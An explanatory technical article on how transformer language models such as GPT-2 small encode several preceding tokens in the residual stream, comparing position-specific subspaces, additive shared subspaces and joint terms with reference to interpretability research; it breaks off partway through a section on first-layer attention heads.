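# How transformer language models encode several preceding tokens in one activation vector

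## How earlier tokens reach one position in a transformer

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. At each position, the model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector, and it predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. A good prediction needs information about more than the last token. Almost anything might follow "of", but the word after "the United States of" is nearly always "America". So the vector at "of" must contain information about "United" and "States" as well as "of" itself. There are several ways to encode a few tokens in one vector, and they differ in what the rest of the model can recover.

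GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient running example because much of the research uses it. Its vectors have 768 numbers. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network).

### The residual stream

The model starts by looking its token up in a table, the embedding, which supplies a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector, and no layer overwrites it. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ performs the update

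h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(MLP)

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one.

An MLP processes each position separately, while an attention head can read only from the current position and earlier ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the resulting proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. If a neuron in layer 9 responds to the token two places back, some attention head must have moved information about that token to the current position, and the residual stream must have held it until the neuron read it.

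Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who compared the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Token embeddings mostly occupied a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves many free for other information. But demand for them is high, because every layer uses the same stream and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also wrote that subspaces of the stream are often dedicated to tokens other than the present one. They stated this as a belief rather than a measurement, to support using the name "residual stream" instead of the older "embedding".

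Nothing singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the previous token to occupy, say, coordinates 100 to 163. If it has a place in the vector, that place is a set of directions, and it is hard to check for because researchers have to find those directions first.

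### What an attention head reads and writes

Write x_j for the residual stream at position j as a head receives it. The head multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_V, which yields a short "value" vector. It averages the value vectors, using attention weights A_ij that are positive and add up to one over the positions j up to i. Then it multiplies the average by another matrix, W_O, which brings the result back to full width. In one line, the head adds this at position i:

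h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The product W_O W_V, called the head's OV circuit, determines what information the head takes from a position and how that information is represented when it reaches the current position. The weights A_ij come from the QK circuit, which consists of W_Q and W_K. The head computes a score x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j for every j, then applies a softmax to the scores to get the weights.

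One can study the two circuits separately, and Elhage and colleagues have a neat thought experiment to show why. Run the model once and record all the attention weights. Run it again with the weights frozen at the recorded values. Every head is now a linear map, and its output at position i is literally a sum with one term for each position it attends to. A head with frozen weights cannot write anything that depends on two tokens jointly. Joint dependence has to come in through the weights, which do depend on the tokens, or through an MLP, whose nonlinear activation function can respond to a combination of inputs and to neither of them alone. (Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each read, muddies this a little. Elhage and colleagues mostly set it aside.)

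*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives the matrix sizes for GPT-2 small: W_V takes 768 numbers down to 64, and W_O takes those 64 back up to 768. Their product is a 768-by-768 matrix with a rank of only 64. Whatever the text, the head's output is a weighted sum of the 64 columns of W_O, so it always lies in the space those columns span, called the head's write subspace. Similarly, the 64 rows of W_V span the head's read subspace, and the head picks up nothing that lies at right angles to all of those rows.

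Each attention head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so any 12 heads, such as those in one layer, could exactly fill the stream without overlapping. The model's 144 heads can't all have separate subspaces, because they would need 9,216 dimensions, even before counting the embedding and the MLPs.

Heads can also use far fewer than 64 dimensions. Merullo and colleagues split the matrices of heads in GPT-2 small into rank-one pieces and found pairs of heads that communicate through one or two dimensions. In sentences where the model must choose between two names, zeroing a single piece generally weakened a later head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 percent. The signals were simple, roughly "avoid the first name" or "avoid the other one". Merullo and colleagues found no such narrow channel between previous-token heads and the later heads that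 use them. This is about what one would expect, since identifying one token out of tens of thousands takes much more information than choosing between two names.

### Previous-token heads

A previous-token head puts most of its attention on the token just before the current one. In the ideal case, the weight on position i−1 is 1 and every other weight is 0, so the sum above reduces to W_O W_V x_(i−1). In the first layer, x_(i−1) is little more than the previous token's embedding, so the head adds a transformed copy of that embedding to the current vector. The copy need not resemble an ordinary embedding, because the OV circuit can map it to quite different directions from those the current token uses.

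The QK circuit needs information about position to find its target. Some models, including GPT-2, add a position vector to the stream at the start. Others build position into the attention scores, and the popular rotary method does this so that the scores encode relative distance directly. Elhage and colleagues explain that when the position vectors are sinusoidal, moving by one position is a rotation, so the QK circuit only has to contain the right rotation for position i to score highest with position i−1. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows the result in the weights of a small trained transformer. In the matrix of scores between pairs of positions, the large entries lie just below the diagonal, which means that each position attends to the one before it.

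*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes five attention heads that write position information into new directions. Removing only that part of their output raised the model's loss, its prediction error, by 0.0117 nats. That was 38 times the effect of the control ablations, even though the original position vectors were still in the stream. The proposed explanation is that the original position code shares its directions with token content, so a cleaner copy lets a later QK circuit read position without also reading token content. The five heads share a few directions heavily and each has some private ones, which shows that subspaces can partly overlap.

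A real previous-token head may put only part of its attention on the previous token. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its clearest previous-token head put only around 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and many other heads also put a substantial share there. The researchers split the weight matrices into small pieces and traced much of the behaviour to one pair of pieces that spans several heads in the same layer. Removing the query half of the pair strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that otherwise attended to them. The clearest previous-token head also helped the model attend to punctuation and line breaks. This pattern, in which one attention behaviour is spread over several heads and each head also serves other behaviours, is called attention-head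 superposition.

Suppose an attention head at position i puts 60 percent of its attention on the previous token and 20 percent on the one before that. The head writes information from both tokens into the vector at position i, using the same matrix and the same 64 dimensions for each. Only the weights it applies to them differ.

Relaying can have a similar effect. Say an early previous-token head, with OV matrix W₁, has already copied token i−2 into the vector at position i−1. A later previous-token head, with OV matrix W₂, reads that vector from position i. If the earlier copy falls within its read subspace, it passes on two terms:

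W₂ e(i−1) + W₂ W₁ e(i−2)

where e stands for a token's embedding. Both terms land in the later head's write subspace, although they may occupy different parts of it. This may well be a common route. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suggested that relays of this sort might already supply whatever is useful in the token two back.

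### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the previous token is 'the'". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in activation space and each active feature adds its direction, multiplied by its strength, to the vector. The features can depend on the text in nonlinear ways, as long as the step from features to vector is linear. A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or plane through the origin, or the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to.

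In 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. A model can represent more features than that by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as requiring both that features correspond to directions and that there are more features than dimensions.

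Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Draw three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart.

```
      f2
        \
         \
          o-------- f1
         /
        /
      f3
```

We read a feature off a vector by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's arrow and treating any negative result as zero. The dot product of two different arrows is −½.

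| Active features | Resulting vector | Dot products with f1, f2, f3 | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| f1 and f2 | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| f1, f2 and f3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is perfect when one feature is active. When two are active, it still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are active, the vector is zero, just as it is when none are. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. If the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. Once the features were sparse enough, it represented more of them, with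 some interference, meaning that one feature's activity showed up in the reading of another.

Interference also occurs in transformers trained on real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer model with a 4,096-token vocabulary and a 256-dimensional residual stream. On the direct path from input token to output, the largest positive weight from "IN" is to "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make predictions worse, and it most likely exists because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

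GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so "the previous token is X" is a family of about 50,000 features. A single attention head has only 64 dimensions to write them in, so they must be in superposition. This is the easiest case of superposition because exactly one of the features is active at any position. It gets harder when the same 64 dimensions also encode the token two positions back, because two features are then always active together.

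### The question in symbols

Let a be the token just before the current one and b the token before that. Write each as a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else. Let M1 and M2 be matrices that turn such vectors into vectors in the residual stream. Leaving out the current token and everything else the stream holds, there are three candidates for what it contains about a and b:

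- M1·a + M2·b, where M1 and M2 write to different subspaces
- M1·a + M2·b, where the subspaces of M1 and M2 overlap
- M1·a + M2·b + g(a,b), where g depends on the pair

The sum M1·a + M2·b follows from the architecture. If one head always attends one token back and another always attends two back, each contributes its own matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a set of heads computes exactly a convolution, the sliding-window operation used in image processing. With relays, M2 is a product of two OV matrices and the embedding, as above.

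"Different subspaces" here means that no vector except zero lies in both. A single matrix can then keep M1·a intact and send M2·b to zero for any tokens a and b, and a wide enough later layer can include that matrix in its weights. The subspace for each distance can be called position-specific. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works through such a case in full. After two heads have acted, the stream at one position is a sum of four token embeddings and four position embeddings. The heads that wrote these eight terms rotated each into its own subspace, and a third head could use any of them. In the small transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, only four subspaces of the stream are ever active. But that model has only 32 tokens and 32 positions, and each subspace has 64 dimensions, one for every token and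 every position. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens, too many for each to have its own dimension. Clean separation in the small transformer is therefore good evidence that training can produce this arrangement, but weak evidence that it does so in a model with a full vocabulary.

If the subspaces overlap, the encoding is still additive, with one contribution from each token. But a layer that reads a from the overlapping directions also picks up some of b. How much this interference matters depends on the angles between the directions and on how well the next nonlinearity filters out small errors, as in the picture with the three arrows.

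The joint term g(a,b) covers whatever a sum of separate contributions from a and b cannot express. For example, if b is "New" and a is "York", an MLP neuron that fires on "New York", but not on either word in other contexts, adds a vector that M1 and M2 cannot account for together. Part of M1·a could always be moved into g and called joint, so g should include only what remains after M1 and M2 have accounted for everything a sum can express.

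A model can use more than one of these formulas. For example, early heads could write a and b to separate subspaces, and the MLP just after them could add a joint term for some common pairs.

### Two meanings of "shared subspace"

Discussions of this topic often speak of tokens "sharing a subspace", and the phrase covers two quite different claims.

Different tokens at the same distance from the current position can share a subspace. If M1 is the matrix that maps the previous token's vector to what attention adds to the residual stream, the stream contains M1·cat when the previous token is "cat" and M1·dog when it is "dog". Both vectors lie in the subspace that M1 writes to. With a single previous-token head, this is true for any token because the head's output always lies in the span of the columns of W_O, which do not change with the text. With several such heads, the shared subspace is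 the combined span of what they write.

It can also mean that tokens at different distances share a subspace, with M1·a and M2·b lying in the same subspace or in overlapping ones. This happens if one head writes both tokens, but not if separate heads write them into separate subspaces.

On the position-specific view, tokens share a subspace only when they are at the same distance from the current position. The opposing view is that tokens at different distances share one too. The statement "the tokens share a subspace" is therefore compatible with both views unless it specifies the distances. Finding "cat" and "dog" in the same subspace when each is the previous token is also compatible with both. To distinguish the views, an experiment has to compare tokens at different distances.

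### Which token stood where

The practical stake is whether a later layer can recover which token stood where. Compare the vector for one order of two tokens with the vector for the other order. If the encoding is additive, the difference is

(M1·a + M2·b) − (M1·b + M2·a) = (M1 − M2)(a − b)

If M1 and M2 are equal, this is zero for every pair. The vector then records that "dog" and "bites" both occurred, but not which came first, and no later layer can recover the order from this part of the vector.

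*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that do something close to this. They attend to earlier tokens with weights that decay exponentially over roughly 50 tokens. Their combined output is approximately a bag of the last 50 tokens, which records which tokens occurred but not their order. The decay preserves a little information about order, because it makes M1 a slightly larger multiple of the same matrix than M2. If the weights fall by a factor of e over 50 tokens, neighbouring tokens differ in weight by about 2 percent, and swapping neighbours a and b changes the vector by about 2 percent of M(a − b), where M is the common matrix at the nearer token's weight. The combined output is enough to represent the general topic of a passage, but the model needs other heads to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

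With separate subspaces, the same swap changes the vector by the full size of M1(a − b) in one subspace and M2(a − b) in the other, and a linear read of either subspace is enough to identify the token at that position. With overlapping subspaces and clearly different matrices, the vector still encodes the order, but a read limited to one head's 64 dimensions has to distinguish about 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs and will sometimes confuse them. A joint term adds g(a,b) − g(b,a) to the difference, which helps for exactly the pairs the model has learned to treat as a unit.

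## The view that each earlier position has its own subspace

On this view, a transformer stores the previous token in one set of directions in the residual stream, the token before it in another, and so on for a few more positions. The sets do not overlap, so a later layer can read any of these tokens without interference from the others. This works for any combination of tokens, including those that never occurred in training. The arrangement is also the easiest to reason about, and several theoretical papers build on it.

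### One head and one block for each distance

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) gives a clean construction. Its task uses sequences from a random source in which each token depends only on the n−1 tokens before it. The source differs for each sequence, so the model has to estimate the source's probabilities from the sequence itself.

The first layer has n−1 attention heads. Head h puts all its attention on the token h places back, and its OV circuit copies that token's embedding, unchanged, into a block of coordinates that no other head uses. After this layer, the vector at position t is a row of n blocks:

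[ e(t), e(t−1), e(t−2), …, e(t−n+1) ]

If n = 3 and a text ends in "cat sat", the blocks at "sat" contain "sat", "cat" and the token before "cat". If "cat sat down" occurred earlier in the text, the blocks at "down" contain "down", "sat" and "cat".

A single head in the second layer compares the two vectors with an offset of one block. It matches the current token at "sat" against the one-back token at "down", and the one-back token at "sat" against the two-back token at "down". Both match. In general, the attention score from position i to position j is

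score(i, j) = c · (number of l from 1 to n−1 with x(j−l) = x(i+1−l))

where x(j) is the token at position j and c is a large constant. As c grows, the softmax leaves weight only on the positions with the most matches, which are those where all n−1 tokens match, if there are any. The head averages the tokens at those positions, and that average is the model's prediction. The score is a plain count because each comparison reads one block on each side and picks up nothing from the others.

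*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves a related result for n-gram models whose probabilities are fixed in a table rather than taken from the text. One layer with n−1 heads can reproduce any such model exactly if each head puts all its attention weight on its top-scoring position.

In this construction, head h attends from position t to position t−h. The query at position t is (√(1/t), √(1−1/t)), which has length 1. The key at position j has the same form, with j+h in place of t. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is largest when they are equal, which happens exactly when j = t−h.

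The heads' outputs form n−1 blocks, each as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the entry for the token that the head attended to. An MLP then turns the blocks into a single code for the whole phrase. For "New York", one neuron adds the entry for "York" in the last token's block to the entry for "New" in the block before it, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. Its output is 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. The MLP needs one such neuron for every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two blocks take 100,000 coordinates, but covering all two-token phrases takes 2.5 billion neurons.

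These constructions show what a transformer can do, but Svete and Cotterell say they do not expect real models to work this way. They also prove that a transformer can instead use one head in each of n−1 layers, passing the tokens forward one step at a time. Even a single head in a single layer can pack the last few tokens into one vector. The vector has one entry per vocabulary item, and the size of the entries marks the tokens' positions, like the digits of a decimal number. An MLP with more layers then unpacks them. This last construction has no position-specific subspaces, so the ability to use the last n−1 tokens is not by itself evidence for them.

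### Concatenation in place of addition

Varre and colleagues get their separate blocks from the architecture they use, the disentangled transformer, which Friedman, Wettig and Chen proposed in 2023. According to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), it differs from a standard transformer in that it has no MLPs, uses one attention matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and folds the value matrix into the output matrix. Most importantly for this topic, it appends each head's output to the vector instead of adding it.

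Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) give the formal definition in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. They append head outputs instead of adding them together because the information in added outputs may overlap, making it hard to know which subspace contains what. Appending makes the vector longer with every layer. A layer with m heads multiplies the vector's length by m+1, because each head appends a full-length copy of what it read.

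With GPT-2 small's twelve layers of twelve heads, the final vector would be 13¹², or about 23 trillion, times as long as the initial one. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* counts the routes that information can take through an ordinary attention-only model. At each layer, information either passes through one of the H heads or bypasses them, so there are (H+1)^ℓ routes through ℓ layers. This gives the same number because a disentangled transformer has a separate block for every route.

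Nichani and colleagues also prove that disentangled transformers are equivalent to ordinary attention-only transformers, but this does not strongly support position-specific subspaces. Any ordinary attention-only model has a disentangled version, even if its heads all write to the same 64 dimensions, because a sum is a linear function of the concatenated parts and the later matrices can do the adding. In the other direction, an ordinary model can keep all the blocks separate only if its residual stream is wide enough to hold them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* accordingly describes the disentangled stream as equivalent to a very wide ordinary one in which all activations are almost orthogonal. Varre and colleagues note that addition can replace concatenation in their construction, but this also requires a wide enough stream.

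Varre and colleagues trained such a model, with two heads in its first layer, on a three-token task with a vocabulary of five. Training went through several stages, and by the end one head attended to the token one back and the other to the token two back. Nichani and colleagues used sequences in which each token depended on two or three earlier ones, not necessarily adjacent, and each head learned to attend to a different one. So gradient descent does find the arrangement with one head per distance. But the models were designed to give each head's output its own block, so training determined only which tokens the heads attended to.

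### The four subspaces of a small trained model

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* offers better evidence, because it also examines a trained model that adds its head outputs in the normal way. The model has two layers, with one head in each and no MLPs. It reads a list of item–label pairs followed by one of the items again, and has to produce that item's label. The four active subspaces of its residual stream hold the following:

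| Subspace | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Original embeddings | The current token and its position |
| Written by the layer-1 head | The token and position that this head attends to, which after training are those just before the current one |
| Written by the layer-2 head from original embeddings | The token and position that the layer-2 head attends to |
| Written by the layer-2 head from the layer-1 head's output | The token and position that the layer-1 head had already copied to the place the layer-2 head attends to |

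The algebra gives four routes for any two heads in sequence, whatever the model has learned and however much the four spaces overlap. The trained weights show which of these routes the model learned to use. Each weight matrix has large entries in just one place when it is expressed in terms of the token and position embeddings. The layer-1 head matches each position to the one before it. The layer-2 head compares the query item with the tokens that the layer-1 head copied, and the output layer reads the token that the layer-2 head retrieved.

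The vector at each label is the sum of the label's own embedding and a copy of the item before it. The layer-2 head finds the right label by matching the copied item, and the label's own embedding hardly affects the match. So training can produce a model that adds its head outputs and still reads an earlier token separately from the current one. However, this model had to track only one earlier token, so it never had to separate the token one back from the token two back. Its vocabulary was also tiny, so it had little need to save space in the vector.

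### Why exclusive features can share a subspace

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) offers an explanation for why a language model would use separate dimensions for each distance, even though a large vocabulary gives it strong reason to conserve them. Superposition is usually said to work because features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may matter more. Two features that can never be active together can't interfere with each other, so the model loses little by giving them overlapping directions.

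Huang and Hahn use the previous token as an example. If it is "the", it cannot be any other token, so all its possible values can share one subspace. But nearly every position has both a previous token and a token two back, so the model does better when the features for one are at right angles to the features for the other.

They tested this on a small network of the kind that Elhage, Hume and colleagues used to study superposition. It compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

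h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of 40 feature values, h is the compressed vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The features came in two groups of 20. A quarter of the time, a given group had no active feature. The rest of the time it had exactly one, with a random strength between 0 and 1. The network received no labels showing which features belonged to which group.

After training, the network's reconstructions left about 6 percent of the variance unexplained. Features from the same group had overlapping directions, while features from different groups were orthogonal. The network packed each group's 20 features into a five-dimensional subspace and left two of its 12 dimensions unused.

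As a rough calculation, suppose each token in a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 has a random unit vector in 64 dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1/8 in size, positive or negative. If only one token is present, we can identify it by taking the dot product of the activation vector with every token's vector. The right token scores 1 and the best of the 49,999 wrong ones scores about 0.5, which leaves a comfortable margin.

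A second token, from another distance, can share the same 64 dimensions by using its own independent set of random directions. The sum of k such token vectors has a length of about √k, and the wrong scores grow in proportion. With two tokens, the best wrong score is about 0.7, and the right score is no longer exactly 1 because the other token shifts it a little. With four tokens, the best wrong score is about 1, roughly equal to the right score. If each token had its own 64 dimensions, the scores would stay at 1 and 0.5 however many tokens there were.

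Training can produce better directions than random ones, and a later layer can use a more sophisticated readout than a dot product. Still, the calculation shows why a subspace might hold two tokens fairly well but not four.

The toy model is trained only to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model has to predict the next token. If the token three back rarely helps with prediction, the language model loses little by storing it badly or dropping it. The mutual-exclusion argument is a reason to expect separate subspaces for the tokens a model needs to recover exactly, but we don't know in advance how many of those there are.

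### Factored and joint representations

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested a similar idea on actual transformers. They generated text from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. A fixed code combined the five symbols into a single token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The transformer received only the token, with nothing to indicate that five processes had produced it.

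To predict the next token well, the model has to keep an estimate of the state of every process. Shai and colleagues compare two ways of representing these estimates. A joint representation has a coordinate for every combination of states. A factored representation has a separate subspace for each process, with the subspaces orthogonal to one another. If process n has a state of dimension d_n, the numbers of dimensions are

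joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

We subtract 1 because each set of estimates is normalised, just as probabilities add up to one. With five processes of dimension 3, the joint representation takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

In a four-layer transformer trained with a 120-dimensional residual stream, 11 dimensions were enough to account for 95 percent of the variance in the activations. The factored representation needs 10 dimensions to reach that level, and the joint one needs 135. Because 135 dimensions could not fit in this model's residual stream, the larger models are better evidence. They had 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint representation, and the results were similar.

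To test whether the subspaces were orthogonal, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, and measured how many dimensions the activations spread over. The five counts added up to 14, while the pooled data for all five processes spread over 12 dimensions. If the subspaces were orthogonal, the two numbers would be equal. If they overlapped heavily, the pooled number would be much smaller, as it was before training. So the subspaces were nearly orthogonal.

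A factored representation loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Any given token may then carry information about all five processes or about none, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Its estimates for the five processes become correlated, and separate subspaces cannot represent the correlation, so a model that uses them predicts less accurately. The models still learned the factored representation. Within a few hundred training steps, their activations had collapsed to about 10 dimensions at every noise level. With a fifth of the tokens randomised, the activations stayed close to that number throughout training. At higher noise levels, they slowly expanded into more dimensions, and the models' predictions improved as they did.

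This is good evidence that transformers tend to put separately varying quantities into orthogonal subspaces, even when doing so has some disadvantage. But the quantities here are the states of the hidden processes behind the data, not earlier tokens. Each token carries information about all five processes, and the estimate for any one process draws on every token so far. The token one back and the token two back therefore both affect that process's two-dimensional subspace, so tokens at different distances share subspaces in this model.

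We can extend the result to earlier tokens only if we assume that a language model tracks "the token one back" and "the token two back" as quantities in their own right. It surely does for some tasks, such as matching a repeated phrase, which requires the exact tokens in order. Other tasks require only what the tokens imply, such as the topic or whether a clause is still open, and the experiment suggests that the model would then organise its activations around those things.

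### Neighbouring tokens depend on each other

One objection to treating the two distances as separate quantities is that neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent. "York" very often has "New" in front of it, and "the" is rarely followed by "of". If models use orthogonal subspaces for things that vary independently, adjacent tokens look like poor candidates for separate subspaces.

Huang and Hahn's own work partly supports the objection. Their method for finding subspaces in real models such as GPT-2 small, neighbour distance minimisation, searches for subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible. It starts with many small subspaces and measures the mutual information between them, which is how much you can learn about the contents of one from the contents of another. If the mutual information between two subspaces stays above a threshold, the method merges them. It might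 well merge the subspaces for two adjacent tokens for this reason.

However, dependence between the tokens does not make separate storage lossy. In the experiment with randomised tokens, the problem was that the model's uncertainty about the state of one process was correlated with its uncertainty about the others. Shai and colleagues prove that a factored representation is lossless whenever the joint estimate is a product of one estimate per factor. Tokens the model has already processed meet this condition because there is no uncertainty about them. If the last two tokens were "New York", the joint estimate puts probability 1 on that pair, which is the product of probability 1 on "York" as the last token and probability 1 on "New" as the one before it. The same is true of every pair, however well one token predicts the other, so two separate subspaces are enough to record exactly which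 pair it was.

Shai and colleagues also trained a model on data in which the five processes formed a chain, each influenced by those above it. The processes were now dependent, but given the tokens, uncertainty about one process was still uncorrelated with uncertainty about the others. The model again learned a factored representation.

The mutual-exclusion argument doesn't really need features in different groups to be independent either, although Huang and Hahn describe them that way and sample them independently in their toy model. Two features with overlapping directions interfere whenever they are active together, and the features for the tokens one and two back are active together whether or not they are independent.

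Dependence between tokens does make separate subspaces less useful. If a model recovers "York" clearly and the token before it only roughly, it can predict "New" and usually be right. It can then tolerate more interference between adjacent tokens than the calculation with random directions implies, since most of the wrong candidates were never plausible. Using a full 64 dimensions for "New" is also somewhat wasteful when "York" already provides most of the information. The objection therefore doesn't show that separate subspaces lose information, but it does weaken the case that a model with limited space would use them.

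The dependence between tokens also matters for prediction, since what follows "New York" is not a blend of what follows "New" and what follows "York". A model that stores the two tokens in separate subspaces can still account for this, because an MLP can read both subspaces and add a joint term for the pair.

### How many subspaces fit

The tightest limit on this view is the number of dimensions. Each attention head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace, and the 768-dimensional residual stream has room for at most twelve separate subspaces of that size. The current token needs at least one, and giving the other eleven to earlier tokens would leave no room for position, topic, syntax or the prediction itself. If we set aside half the stream for these, which seems modest, the rest has room for only the current token and five earlier ones.

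The model can fit more than twelve blocks by making them smaller, because a head doesn't have to use all 64 of its dimensions. With 32 dimensions each, 24 blocks would fit. In the calculation with random directions, the best wrong token would then score about two thirds, up from a half, which leaves less margin for other sources of noise. The model can also reuse space, because the limit of twelve applies only to what the stream holds at any one layer. If a head in layer 3 has read the token four back and no later layer needs it, another component can delete it and free its dimensions.

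Separate subspaces take up even more room if several heads attend to the previous token at once, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found in their four-layer model. If six heads split the job and each writes to its own 64 dimensions, they use half of GPT-2 small's residual stream for a single distance, unless they write to overlapping directions. Information can also be relayed through heads in successive layers. There are 23 trillion routes through twelve layers of twelve heads, and almost all of them must share dimensions with others.

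GPT-2 can attend to 1,024 tokens, so it cannot carry every earlier token forward in its own subspace. The residual stream has enough dimensions to give separate subspaces to at most the nearest few tokens, whose exact order also matters most for predicting the next word. Tokens further back have to share dimensions, if the stream carries them individually at all.

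## The view that earlier tokens are added together in one subspace

An attention head that attends to several tokens writes a weighted sum of them into a single subspace. On the additive view, the model normally stores recent tokens as sums of this kind, and later layers have to work with those sums.

Let a, b and c be the tokens one, two and three back, and suppose a head gives them attention weights α₁, α₂ and α₃. If M is the matrix that takes a token through the embedding and the head's OV circuit, the head writes

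M(α₁·a + α₂·b + α₃·c)

This view is the additive formula from earlier, with M1 = α₁M and M2 = α₂M. The matrices for different distances differ only in scale, so they write to the same subspace. Any linear map that sends M2·b to zero for every b also sends M1·a to zero for every a. A later layer that needs the previous token on its own must therefore get it from another head or use a nonlinear readout.

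### A head that looks two tokens back

TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, includes a small two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines two heads in its first layer. It runs the model once with only the position vectors and once with only the token embeddings. Comparing the two runs shows how much of a head's attention depends on distance alone.

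In the position-only run, the look-back-two head puts about 0.59 of its attention on the token two positions back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 on the token three positions back. When token embeddings are included and the results are averaged over random tokens, the peak flattens and the head computes roughly a weighted average of the last five tokens. Layer normalisation is a likely cause, because adding a token embedding makes the position vector a smaller share of the input.

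The other head is a previous-token head, but it too writes a sum of a few tokens. When its attention is computed from position alone, practically all of it goes to the previous token. When the tokens are included, about 0.07 goes to the current token and about 0.07 to the token two back.

These sums are good enough for some tasks. According to a companion post, *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, a head that averages the last four or five tokens can work with an induction head to continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens. The induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies what followed it.

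### How attention falls off with distance

In 2025, Alex Gibson separated position from content in a similar way for GPT-2 small. The attention score for position i is the sum of a part that depends on the position and a part that depends on the token x(i) found there. The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product, so the attention weight is

A(i) = k(i)·f(x(i)) / Σ_j k(j)·f(x(j))

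Gibson calls k, scaled to sum to one, the head's positional kernel. It is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same. In the first layer the split is almost exact, because each head's input is a token embedding plus a position vector. Layer normalisation rescales that input by a nearly constant factor, between about 0.15 and 0.175.

The twelve first-layer heads, numbered from 0, have kernels of a few basic shapes:

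| Heads | Positional kernel | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Falls off sharply | Attend mainly to the last five tokens |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Decays slowly, over about 50 tokens | Average over the surrounding text |
| 1, 5 | Slow decay in head 1, nearly uniform in head 5 | Attend to earlier copies of the current token |
| 11 | Nearly uniform | Unclear |

The kernels of heads 3, 4 and 7 weight earlier tokens by their distance from the current token, and these weights hardly change with what the current token is. A given phrase therefore produces much the same sum wherever it appears, which is useful if a later neuron has to recognise it.

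Gibson measures the spread of a kernel by 1/Σk(i)², which equals m when the head attends equally to m tokens. The look-back-two head's position-only weights give 1/(0.59² + 0.28² + 0.10²), or about 2.3 tokens. A kernel that falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens gives about 100 tokens.

### Six heads and one bag of tokens

The denominator in the formula for A(i) depends on every token the head can attend to, so a larger f for b lowers the weight on a. The head's output is therefore not strictly a sum of one fixed contribution from each token.

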